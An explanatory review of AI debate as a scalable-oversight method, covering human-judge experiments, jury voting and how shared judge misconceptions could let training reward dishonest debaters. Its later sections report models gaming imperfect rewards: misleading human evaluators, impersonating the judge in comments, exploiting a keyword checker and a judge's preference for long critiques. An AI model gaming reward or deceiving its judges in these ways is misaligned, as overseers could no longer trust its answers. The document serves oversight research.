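The tone of the arguments may have made it easier for people to change their minds. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash classified the persuasion strategies in the transcripts. Both found that debaters used conflicting evidence in about two thirds of debates and rarely tried to build rapport or appeal to feelings. In that respect, the debates resembled Velez and Liu's civil rebuttals more than their hostile ones.

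### Confident judges moved in both directions

The researchers also divided the sessions by how confident judges were in their first answer. The counts and the accuracy before the debate are again calculated from the published percentages.

| Initial confidence | Corrective reversals | Harmful reversals | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0–40) | 61.5% (16 of 26) | 11.8% (4 of 34) | 57%, 77% |
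| Moderate (40–70) | 50.0% (35 of 70) | 20.2% (18 of 89) | 56%, 67% |
| High (70–100) | 33.3% (23 of 69) | 13.1% (21 of 160) | 70%, 71% |

*Each reversal rate is a share of the judges who could have made that change: those who began wrong for corrective reversals and those who began right for harmful ones.*

Debate corrected mistaken judges less often the more confident they were, with the correction rate falling from 61.5% to 33.3%. This decline doesn't show that confident judges were biased, since even a fair-minded judge needs stronger evidence to give up a firmer belief.

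Judges' initial confidence matters for oversight. Across all sessions, debate corrected 31 more judges than it misled, and judges who started with low or moderate confidence accounted for a net gain of 29. Among highly confident judges, debate corrected 23 and misled 21, so their overall accuracy rose by only about one point.

Confident judges changed their answers in 44 of 229 sessions, and those who were wrong were more likely to switch than those who were right. But 70% of confident judges were right at the start, so debate could mislead many more of them than it could correct. On questions where half of the confident judges started out wrong, the same switching rates would raise their accuracy by about 10 points. Experimenters could use these rates to estimate how often honest debaters win, which matters for training, but the estimate would also depend on how many judges start out wrong.

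Harmful reversals showed no clear trend with confidence and were most common at moderate confidence. The low-confidence rates are based on few sessions. If every session were independent, the corrective rate of 61.5% could plausibly be from 43% to 78%.

Harmful reversals were much more common with consultancy than with debate at every confidence level, falling from 40.7% at low confidence to 26.7% at high confidence. Corrective reversals fell less steeply than in debate, from 53.6% to 41.9%. At high confidence, consultancy corrected a larger share of mistaken judges than debate did, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.29). Mistaken judges who are very confident may find it easier to keep their answer when a debater defends it.

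### Confidence after the arguments

The experiment also measured whether judges' confidence matched their accuracy. The researchers used the Brier score, as Recchia and colleagues did in their chat experiment:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

Here confidence is a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. Someone who is 90% confident scores 0.01 when they are right and 0.81 when they are wrong, so confident mistakes raise the score a lot. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

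| Format | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 0.272 | 0.231 |
| Consultancy | 0.266 | 0.335 |

After consultancy, judges scored much worse than someone who always says 50%. After debate, they scored slightly better than that person.

Rahman and colleagues describe the difference as better calibration, but a Brier score also improves when people get more answers right. Someone who is always 80% confident would score 0.22 if right 70% of the time and 0.28 if right 60% of the time. Accuracy was roughly 70% after debate and 60% after consultancy, so accuracy alone could account for more than half of the gap between 0.231 and 0.335.

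Judges were still overconfident after debate, especially when their stated confidence was above 80%. If they had stated 70% confidence in every verdict, they would have scored 0.21, better than their actual score. Before giving more weight to confident judges' verdicts, a developer would need to check that more confident judges were right more often.

Judges probably used the confidence scale to report how sure they felt, rather than the probability that they were right. With only two answers to choose from, a person who thinks theirs has a 30% chance of being right should choose the other. Yet judges gave ratings of 40 or lower before 60 of the debates, and they were right in 57% of those sessions. The Brier score treats these low ratings as poor calibration. Experimenters could avoid the problem by asking for the probability that the claim is true.

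Mainstream judges who began and ended with the wrong answer became more confident in it, by 20 points after consultancy and 10 points after debate. The increase after debate may reflect who was left in this group rather than backlash. The group excludes judges whom the honest debater persuaded to switch to the right answer. Those who remained had found the dishonest debater more convincing, so it isn't surprising that they became more confident.

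To measure movement in all judges, the researchers counted confidence in a right answer as positive and confidence in a wrong one as negative. In debate, both groups moved about 15 points towards the truth on average. In consultancy, mainstream judges moved 12.6 points away from it (p = 0.05), and sceptics moved 6.9 points towards it, which was not statistically significant. Individual judges varied a lot, and only about 59% of debate sessions moved the judge towards the truth.

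### The same judges tried consultancy first

Rahman and colleagues did not randomly assign judges to consultancy or debate. All 68 judges did consultancy sessions first, so those who went on to judge debates had more practice by then. The researchers also chose only 51 of them for the debates, favouring people who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well.

They didn't know noticeably more about the claims, since they started at 63.2% in debate and the full group had started at 61.4% in consultancy. But they may have been better at using arguments. They had also spent several sessions with an AI adviser who was often wrong, which could have taught them to be careful. Greater caution would explain why debate produced fewer harmful reversals, but caution alone should also have reduced corrective reversals, which stayed about as common. Being better at using arguments could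 explain both results.

This weakens the comparison between debate and consultancy more than the other problems do. The researchers could partly repair it by comparing the 51 debate judges with their own earlier consultancy sessions, but debate would still have an advantage because the judges had already practised. A new experiment would need to randomize which format each judge did first.

The 7-point gain within debate doesn't depend on that comparison. But no judges answered twice without hearing any arguments, so some might have corrected themselves just by thinking about the claim for another ten minutes.

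The number of sessions also makes the results look more certain than they are. The 896 sessions came from 68 people, who averaged 6.6 consultancies each, and those chosen for the debates averaged 8.8 debates. Each of the 121 claims came up about seven times. Sessions are not independent, because a careful judge will tend to do well in all of their sessions and most judges will struggle with the same difficult claims. Some of the paper's tests, including the one for harmful reversals among mainstream judges, treat every session as independent, so their p-values are probably too small. The statistical model that compares the groups across formats does allow for differences between judges, and it showed no significant effect.

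### Asking questions and reading transcripts

These judges took part in the debate, unlike the people who read finished transcripts in some of the story experiments. Khan and colleagues found that asking questions made no difference to accuracy, but their judges had no views to defend. A sceptic may have an objection that neither debater raises. In a live debate, the sceptic can ask about it and hear both sides respond, while someone reading a finished transcript may reject an argument because it doesn't address that objection.

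Judges also had to write at least 50 characters in every round, which made it harder to ignore the opposing case. Someone paid to read a long transcript and pick a winner might give that case less attention.

For these reasons, the results apply most directly to live debate. Having people judge finished transcripts is cheaper, but developers who did this would need to check that committed judges still improved.

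### Climate claims and AI judges

The final version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, published at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2025, adds human judges for claims about climate change. Debate beat consultancy on both topics, by 4 to 10 points. The margin for COVID-19 was 10 points, so the margin for climate change was presumably about 4.

The researchers also gave GPT-4o the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of the human judges and asked it to judge debates in character. It was right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew about these personas, compared with 69.8% without a persona and 70.1% for the people themselves. However, the personas did not make its verdicts more like those of the people it was imitating. It agreed with them 66% of the time with a persona and 68% without one.

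## Judges who start with a false picture of a technology

In the COVID-19 experiment, a person's general outlook barely predicted which claims they would get wrong. By contrast, Maria Victoria Carro and colleagues wrote the questions for *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* so that one mistaken general belief should lead to many specific errors. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a single debate. But they had started out doing worse than guessing, so some of that rise could have happened without their learning anything.

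### One false belief that leads to others

The questions cover ten developments in science and technology that many people haven't followed closely, such as nuclear fusion, quantum computers, images of black holes and lab-grown models of embryos. For each, Carro and colleagues wrote a true and a false general statement, then ten pairs of specific statements that fit the two general ones, for 100 pairs in all. The table paraphrases some of the statements about supersonic aircraft.

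| Statement | True version | False version |
|---|---|---|
| General | Humans have developed aircraft that fly faster than sound | Humans have not managed to build aircraft that do this reliably |
| US policy in the 1970s | The US banned supersonic passenger flights, which held back an existing market | The US paid for exploratory research, then decided that supersonic travel wasn't viable |
| An accident in 2000 | It involved a commercial flight and disrupted the market | It involved a test flight and showed that such aircraft weren't feasible |

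The British-French supersonic airliner Concorde entered service in 1976. Someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will find the false account of US policy more plausible, because they would see nothing to ban.

The link between general and specific beliefs was fairly weak. Across the human experiments, people's first answer to a specific question matched their general belief 67% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the two were unrelated.

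These beliefs were also weak, as Carro and colleagues intended. They wanted questions with verifiable answers, which the political topics on which people hold firm views often lack. A person with the wrong idea about nuclear fusion may have formed it while reading the question, so it is probably about as easy to give up as the students' expectation of guilt in the mock trial.

The answer key may contain mistakes, since no subject experts checked it, so a well-informed judge could lose points for defensible answers. The statement that 3D printing has enabled people to make human organs is marked true, but that depends on what counts as an organ. The account of US policy marked false is partly right, because the US government funded the development of a supersonic airliner until Congress ended the program in 1971.

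### One debate per judge

Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 people through Prolific and kept 507 of them, divided between five versions of the experiment. In the basic version, each person went through these steps:

1. They chose between the two general statements about a topic.
2. They chose between two specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.
3. They read a finished debate about the specific statements.
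4. They answered a question about an undisputed detail, to show that they had been paying attention.
5. They chose between the specific statements again and gave a new confidence rating.

Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the debates in three rounds, with at most 100 words per debater in each round. The debaters had no source text to quote, and the judges had agreed not to look anything up. Judges could therefore rely only on how plausible each case sounded and on anything they already half knew. In the debate about US policy, for example, one debater brought up Concorde, a name many judges would recognize. The other, writing its opening statement at the same time, argued, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist."

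That argument resulted from a rule that each debater had to argue in line with one of the two general statements. Whoever defended the false account of US policy therefore had to deny that reliable supersonic aircraft existed. Carro and colleagues added the rule to stop the debaters from drifting towards the same position, but it may also have made the dishonest debater easier to catch. Without it, that debater could have admitted that Concorde flew and disputed only what the government did about it.

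Each person judged only one debate, so nobody could improve through practice, as the judges in the COVID-19 experiment may have done. The researchers excluded people who failed the attention question or finished too quickly, so the figures describe fairly attentive judges. Where necessary, they also removed people at random to balance the numbers of judges with true and false general beliefs.

### Debate compared with consultancy

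Another group questioned a single consultant, also Claude Opus 4.5, over three rounds. The counts in the table are calculated from the percentages Carro and colleagues published.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 92 | 80 |
| Right before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Right after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Wrong to right | 19 of 54 | 16 of 39 |
| Right to wrong | 4 of 38 | 18 of 41 |
| Average confidence before and after | 58, 68 | 57, 73 |

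The improvement in debate was statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests (p = 0.028), but the small decline in consultancy was not.

About 43% of judges switched answers after talking to a consultant, compared with 25% after reading a debate. But the consultants misled roughly as many people as they corrected, as one would expect if judges tended to agree with the consultant whichever answer it defended. Judges who talked to a consultant also gained the most confidence. An experimenter who measured only whether judges changed their minds would conclude that consultancy worked better than debate.

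The difference between the two formats is less certain than the improvement within debate. Their final scores differ by nine points, which could easily be chance in groups of this size. The number of advisers was also not the only difference, since consultancy judges asked questions while debate judges read a finished transcript. Debate judges also earned more, averaging £16.93 an hour compared with £11.48 for consultancy judges.

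### Could doubt alone explain the improvement?

The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debates, but they could have made slightly more than half of that gain (8.7 of 16.3 points) without learning anything. If the debates had only made them all so unsure that they guessed between the two answers, their accuracy would still have risen to about 50%. With only 92 judges, the final 57.6% is also hard to distinguish from guessing, because its 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 67%.

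Guessing explains the individual changes of answer less well. If every judge had ended up guessing, about 46 would have switched, but only 23 did. If the debates had instead left half of the judges guessing and had no effect on the rest, about a quarter of those who were first right and a quarter of those who were first wrong would have switched. That would have meant 13 or 14 corrections and 9 or 10 harmful reversals, and accuracy would have reached only about 46%.

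Debate corrected 19 (35%) of the judges who began with the wrong answer and misled 4 (11%) of those who began with the right one. A gap that large would be unlikely if judges were switching at random (p = 0.008 on Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts).

An appendix to the paper also divides the judges by their general belief.

| General belief | Judges | Right before | Right after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
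|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% | 6 of 18 | 2 of 29 |
| False | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% | 13 of 36 | 2 of 9 |

Most of the improvement came from judges with a false general belief. But their accuracy was still below 50% at the end, so doubt alone could have produced their entire gain. The judges with a true general belief are more informative because they started above 50%, so doubt would have lowered their accuracy, but their accuracy rose. However, only eight of them changed their answer, and neither group's improvement was significant after correction.

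Better evidence comes from two other versions of the experiment, in which people read a debate and answered alone before discussing it. Including the first group, 324 judges had each read one debate about the question they answered.

| Version | Judges | Right before | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate only | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Before a discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% |
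| Before a discussion with two AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% |
| All three | 324 | 48.5% | 58.6% |

Together, these judges started close to 50% accuracy, so a drift towards guessing could explain at most 1.5 of the 10 points they gained. Debate corrected 35% of those who began wrong and misled 16% of those who began right. Carro and colleagues tested the three groups separately, and only the first improved significantly. Even so, the combined figures are stronger evidence that the debates helped than the first group's result is, and they suggest that the typical benefit is closer to 10 points than 16.

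### What a group without a debate would add

The first group may have started low partly by bad luck. Before seeing any arguments, people in the other four versions answered correctly about 51% of the time on the same set of questions. If some of the 92 judges guessed and were unlucky, they would probably have done better the second time even without reading any arguments.

The order of the questions could have had a similar effect. Participants chose a general statement just before the first specific question, which may have made them more likely to pick the specific answer that matched it. If this influence had weakened by the time they answered again, judges with a false general belief would have answered more accurately.

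To measure both effects, experimenters could ask another group the same questions twice, with a few minutes of unrelated reading in between. If that group went from 41% to 45%, only 12 of the 16 points would be due to the debate. The group's actual change would probably be small, because people tend to repeat an answer they gave a few minutes earlier. Carro and colleagues did not recruit such a group and instead used each judge's first answer as the baseline. This accounts for what judges already knew, but not for changes that would have happened without the debate.

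### A related claim that nobody debated

A debate that corrects someone's general belief should also help them answer related questions. To test this, Carro and colleagues had 89 people read a debate about one claim and then answer a question about a different claim on the same topic. For example, someone who had read about US policy in the 1970s might be asked what kind of flight was involved in an accident in 2000.

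These people were right 50.6% of the time before the debate and 58.4% afterwards. The second figure was not significantly above 50% (confidence interval 49% to 67%). It was close to the 57.6% for people who answered the debated question, and Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carries over to related questions.

The experiment doesn't establish this, though it may be true. The difference between the two groups could plausibly be anywhere from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other. The questions before and after the debate also differed, and the second may have been easier. A group that answered the second question without reading a debate would show whether it was easier.

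### Which judges to trust

Carro and colleagues also checked whether confident judges were more likely to be right after a debate. In a combined sample, 61% of all judges were right, compared with 74% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or higher and 75% of those at 85 or higher. A developer could therefore get more reliable verdicts by using only those from confident judges, but a cutoff of 85 would discard most verdicts, since fewer than three in ten judges reached it.

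Judges' confidence was a much less useful guide to their accuracy after consultancy. It rose by 16 points on average, while their accuracy fell slightly.

Judges who began with low confidence improved about 4 to 5 points more than those who began with high confidence. This fits the pattern in the COVID-19 experiment, but none of the differences here was statistically significant, so it is still only a reasonable guess that unsure judges benefit more from debate.

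### AI models as judges

The AI models that judged the same debates gave mixed results. Most already knew the answers, so debate could add little. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9% and Gemma, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's drop was not quite significant. Weaker AI judges did better in other research. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debate helped such judges once they were above a certain level of ability. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), an extra round of rebuttal helped a deliberately weakened judge more than it helped a standard judge.

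### Three votes instead of one

A judge who is right 57.6% of the time is still wrong on more than two questions in five. One remedy is to have several people judge the same debate and take a majority vote. If each of five judges is right with probability p, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The three terms are the chances that exactly three, four or five of the judges are right. The majority is right 64% of the time at p = 57.6%, the accuracy of individual judges after the debate, but only 34% of the time at p = 41.3%, their accuracy before it. Majority voting raises accuracy when individual judges are right more than half the time and lowers it when they are right less than half the time. A debate that moves judges' accuracy from below 50% to above it therefore helps a jury more than it helps a single judge.

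Carro and colleagues tested this by sorting 216 people who had already judged debates in the different versions of the experiment into 72 groups of three. The members of each group had read the same debate. Majority votes were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards (p = 0.028). This 19-point gain was larger than the individual members' 13-point gain, as expected from the formula. Because these are mostly the same people and answers as before, the result is not separate evidence that debate works.

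When confident judges' votes counted for more, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. That is the highest final score in the human experiments, but weighted voting led simple voting by only two groups out of 72 both before and after the debate, so accuracy improved by the same amount under both methods.

Discussion did not measurably improve accuracy. In one version, two to four people talked in a chat room for 3 to 10 minutes after reading the debate, with a researcher as neutral coordinator. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another version, one person exchanged views with two AI models, each defending one of the statements. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which was not statistically significant. Separate votes look like the better choice for a developer, since they are cheaper to collect and don't let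 people copy one another's mistakes.

### When the jurors share a mistake

The formula assumes that judges err independently, but people with the same false belief tend to be wrong about the same questions. Suppose 80% of judges are right on each question in one half of the set and only 35.2% on each question in the other half, for an average of 57.6%. The last column of the table shows how juries would do in that case.

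| Judges voting | Each right 57.6% of the time on every question | Each right 41.3% of the time on every question | Half the questions at 80%, half at 35.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 41% | 58% |
| 3 | 61% | 37% | 59% |
| 5 | 64% | 34% | 59% |
| 101 | 94% | 4% | 50% |

A very large jury would get nearly all of the first half right and nearly all of the second half wrong. Adding judges removes errors that differ from person to person, but not errors that most people share.

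In groups of three where most members held the true general belief, the vote was right 67% of the time before the debate and 83% afterwards. In groups where most held the false one, the share of correct votes rose from 19% to 42%, which was still less than half.

Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue for juries on theoretical grounds in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). As Carro and colleagues describe the argument, a dishonest debater can win by exploiting a judge's systematic errors, and a diverse jury could reduce this risk. An argument that exploits one person's misconception has to persuade a majority of the jury, which is harder if the members have different misconceptions. A larger jury offers no protection if all its members have the same misconception.

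Nobody has tested this properly with people. Carro and colleagues compared diverse and uniform juries, but only with AI models as jurors. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member juries from 58.3% to 64.3% when the members were different models with different invented backgrounds, but it didn't help juries of seven copies of one model. It isn't clear whether the different models or the different backgrounds caused the improvement, and the researchers didn't try voting with the diverse juries.

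Using different AI models may not produce independent errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that the errors of jurors copied from one model were very highly correlated, up to 0.97, where 1 means they always err together. Juries that mixed model families also did worse than they would have with independent errors. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best jury of three strong AI judges was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge.

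People probably vary more than AI models do, but recruiting a varied group won't help much if most of the public has the same wrong idea about a topic. Developers could first ask potential jurors about their general beliefs, as this experiment did, and make sure that each jury includes people who disagree. When most people hold the false belief, that would mean choosing more jurors from the minority than a random draw would supply. Developers wouldn't need to know which side was right, only that people were divided.

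## What shared bias among judges does to debate as a training method

Judges who share a misconception will get a single debate wrong. The harm is greater if developers use verdicts to train the debaters, because each wrong verdict rewards the debater who relied on the misconception. Over thousands of debates, a debater can learn which false answers people tend to accept.

### Errors that average out and errors that debaters can learn

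Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what developers would have to show before relying on a system trained by debate. Of the errors human judges make, they worry only about systematic ones, because random ones "should wash out over the course of training".

Suppose a judge returns the wrong verdict with probability e, whatever the debaters say. Then, with a win worth 1 and a loss worth 0,

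expected reward = e + (1 − 2e) × (reward from a judge who never errs)

If e, the chance that a judge picks the wrong winner, is 30%, a debater who deserves to win every time wins 70% of the time, and one who deserves to lose every time wins 30%. Honesty still wins more often, so training still favors it, but more slowly. Training favors dishonesty only if e is above 50%.

Much of the evidence on how judges' shared bias affects training comes from research on the automatic checkers that reward AI models for correct answers in mathematics and programming. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, concludes that the structure of a checker's errors matters more than how often they occur. In one experiment it describes, Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of the training questions, chosen at random so that the model had no pattern to exploit. The model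 still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. But another model's training collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed, and random errors can lower final accuracy if training stops after a fixed amount.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested errors that follow a pattern. They trained models on sums with long decimals, using an otherwise accurate checker that accepted any answer containing a particular word. When the word was "python", the model learned to write computer code followed by an arbitrary number. Gupta and Joshi report that its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after training with an accurate checker. When the word was "Certainly", the model mostly kept reasoning correctly, but its accuracy stalled at 64.3%.

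Egashira and colleagues found that training could collapse even when the checker made very few mistakes at the start. A test of human judges before training could be similarly misleading. If a bias affects only arguments that debaters rarely make at first, the judges will look reliable until the debaters learn to exploit it.

When the checker instead rejected some correct answers because of their format, training was slower, but the model learned to avoid that format and ended at a similar level. In debate, the two kinds of mistake occur together, because each wrong verdict rewards the dishonest debater and penalizes the honest one.

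### How many judges can begin with the wrong answer

The COVID-19 experiment gives a rough idea of how common a false belief must be before training favours it. Among judges who were highly confident in their first answer, 86.9% of those who began right stayed right, and debate corrected 33.3% of those who began wrong. If a share x of such judges begins wrong, then

honest debater's win rate = 0.869(1 − x) + 0.333x = 0.869 − 0.536x

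This falls below half when x is above about 69%.

| Judges who begin wrong | Judges right before the debate | Honest debater's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 71% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% |
| 69% | 31% | 50% |
| 80% | 20% | 44% |
| 100% | 0% | 33% |

When 80% of judges start with the wrong answer, the debate more than doubles their accuracy, but the dishonest debater still wins 56% of the time. An experimenter measuring improvement would call this a success, but the debate would fail as a source of training rewards because it would reward the dishonest debater more often than the honest one.

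In the original game, where both agents may give the same answer, two equally skilled, honest agents should each win about half the time. If 80% of judges start out believing the false answer, an agent that switched to it would raise its win rate to 56%, so training would encourage the switch. If 50% start out believing it, switching would lower the agent's win rate to 40%, and honesty would remain the better strategy.

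This is a numerical version of Irving and Askell's threshold, measured here by the share of judges who begin with the wrong answer. It applies only to confident judges, because at the rates for judges with low or moderate confidence, the honest debater would win at least half the time even if every judge began with the wrong answer. A widespread misconception may therefore do little damage to training unless people hold it firmly.

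The figure of 69% is only illustrative. The correction rate comes from just 69 debates, and the uncertainty in that rate alone puts the threshold between about 58% and 88%. The calculation also covers a single topic and assumes that every judge is confident. Most importantly, it assumes that the two reversal rates stay the same as x rises, but only 30% of the confident judges in the experiment began wrong. Questions that mislead most people probably have more persuasive wrong answers, which would make correction harder and lower the threshold.

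Still, something like the 80% row has happened with real judges. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, the accuracy of judges with a false general belief rose from 20% to 44%, so the dishonest debater won most of their debates. The close match with the table is partly coincidence, since those judges were not all highly confident.

### Why the average win rate can hide the problem

Developers might find that honest debaters win 69% of a set of practice debates and conclude that training will reward honesty. Whether they are right depends on how judges' errors are spread across questions. The next table applies the same formula to two sets of questions. In both, an average of 34% of judges start with the wrong answer.

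| Questions | Judges who begin wrong | Honest debater's win rate | Answer that training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors spread evenly: all questions | 34% | 69% | True |
| Errors concentrated: 80% of questions | 20% | 76% | True |
| Errors concentrated: the other 20% | 90% | 39% | False |

The honest debater wins 69% of debates overall in both sets. But if judges' errors are concentrated in one group of questions, an agent that can recognize those questions will do best by answering them falsely and the rest truthfully. It would look honest in most tests. Majority voting among judges would reinforce both behaviors.

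This can happen only if the agent can predict where judges go wrong, which should be easy when the errors come from a common misconception. Developers could look for groups of questions with such errors by reporting the honest debater's win rate separately for each question or topic.

### What debaters learn from the judge

The debaters in the COVID-19 experiment had not trained against its judges. Irving and Askell note in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that training could teach debaters either to help the judge or to exploit the judge's weaknesses. We therefore can't predict from the calculation whether training would raise or lower the reversal rates.

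There is some evidence that an AI system can exploit human evaluators when they hear from it alone. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), training on an imperfect reward led a model to persuade evaluators even when it was wrong. Rewarding correct answers instead made the model more accurate, but human approval rose only slightly, and in some cases fell.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* tested whether an opponent prevents this, using a weaker AI model as the judge and mathematics problems with known answers. A model trained without an opponent earned rising rewards while its accuracy declined. By 30% of the way through training, it was inserting comments that impersonated the judge or a critic in about 90% of cases. When the researchers also trained a critic to attack the model's solutions, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the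 critic, and then stayed close to that peak. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%.

But the critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials, its replies grew longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long critiques. The researchers prevented this with a word limit and think exploiting the judge is "probably the default result" of debate training without such restrictions.

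They also rewarded a critic for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, whether the solution was right or wrong. The critic learned slowly, even though the same model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones. The researchers suggest that the judge's decisions may have been too noisy or too hard to change. If a model judge with no attachment to either answer is this hard to convince, people with firm beliefs could be harder still, but nobody has tested this by training debaters against such people.

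Style can also influence human judges. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) studied debates about detective stories with 369 judges and found that the style of argument shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side using it, whether or not that side was right.

A judge who changes their answer is open to persuasion, but the merit of the argument may not have persuaded them. This applies even when the judge switches from a wrong answer to the right one, since an honest debater can also win through style. That judge would be just as open to a dishonest debater who argued in the same style.

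If both debaters adopted the style, its effects might cancel out. If only the dishonest one did, and the shift carried over to the confident judges in the COVID-19 experiment, the threshold would fall from 69% to about 53%. This estimate combines two very different experiments, so it shows only that a modest effect could matter. Liu and colleagues told their debaters how to argue, so we don't know whether training would lead debaters to the same styles.

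### A protocol for errors in unknown places

Geoffrey Irving proposed a partial defence in May 2025, in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. The proposal starts from a hypothetical verifier that would give a safe answer if run in full, which would take too much work in practice. The verifier breaks a question into a tree of smaller questions and asks a human about the ones at the ends of the branches. Debate reaches the same answer with less work because the debaters explore only part of the tree.

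The verifier can overcome a human's random errors by asking the same question enough times. Repetition doesn't help when the human is consistently wrong about something, so the verifier has to reach the answer through other questions. Irving thinks this is demanding, and instead looks for a protocol that works under the weaker assumption that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, though nobody knows which ones.

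In the proposed protocol, Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to refute it. The new rule lets Bob replace the human's answers to some questions with any answers he chooses. He must commit to a method for selecting these questions, and they can make up no more than a fraction ε of the total. If Alice's case depends on a misconception that people share, Bob can replace the answers to exactly those questions it affects, and her case fails. A dishonest Bob can also replace correct answers, so Alice can win only with an argument that would survive errors in any set of questions of that size.

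That result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Real debaters would need a practical way to commit to a rule covering an enormous number of questions. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob before the debate and asking the copy each time whether to overrule the human. The copy might have to work out a great deal in advance, and the post leaves this problem open.

It also matters which questions count towards ε. People might be wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally face, but trained debaters could steer most debates towards that 1%. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue similarly in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that when AI systems that do research are trained on human approval, the remaining mistakes are concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Developers can see which questions trained debaters put to people, but they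 would still have to assume that people answer nearly all of them correctly.

In a comment on Irving's post, Wei Dai asked how an experiment could establish ε when many of the questions have no known answers to compare with people's. Dai also doubted that many true statements would have arguments robust enough for Alice to win. Dai's example replaces the human with a perfect source of answers about whether computer programs eventually stop. Only a tiny fraction of the answers the source could give are relevant to a debate about one program, so Bob could overrule all of them. Alice would then lose despite being right, unless she could prove the answer without the source.

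Irving replied that developers could sometimes estimate ε by paying for better answers, for example from larger teams with more expertise and time. Otherwise, they could raise ε until the protocol stopped making progress on useful work, then lower it slightly. Irving conceded that the second option "isn't amazing" and didn't address the example about programs.

Both options have trouble with widely shared misconceptions. A team of experts will expose mistakes that come from haste or ignorance, but not a misconception that the experts also hold. The second option sets ε by how much interference the work can tolerate, regardless of how often people are wrong. If people are wrong more often than ε allows, Bob can't overrule all of their mistakes, and a dishonest Alice may still win.

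The proposal also depends on people answering the small questions better than the original one. Bowkis and colleagues warn that some small questions, such as how much weight an experiment deserves, will still require judgement, and that experts will disagree about them. Buhl and colleagues suggest measuring human error in fields such as mathematics, where researchers can check the answers, though the results may not apply to other fields. They also suggest letting debaters block the types of claim that people tend to misjudge, which requires developers to know which types those are.
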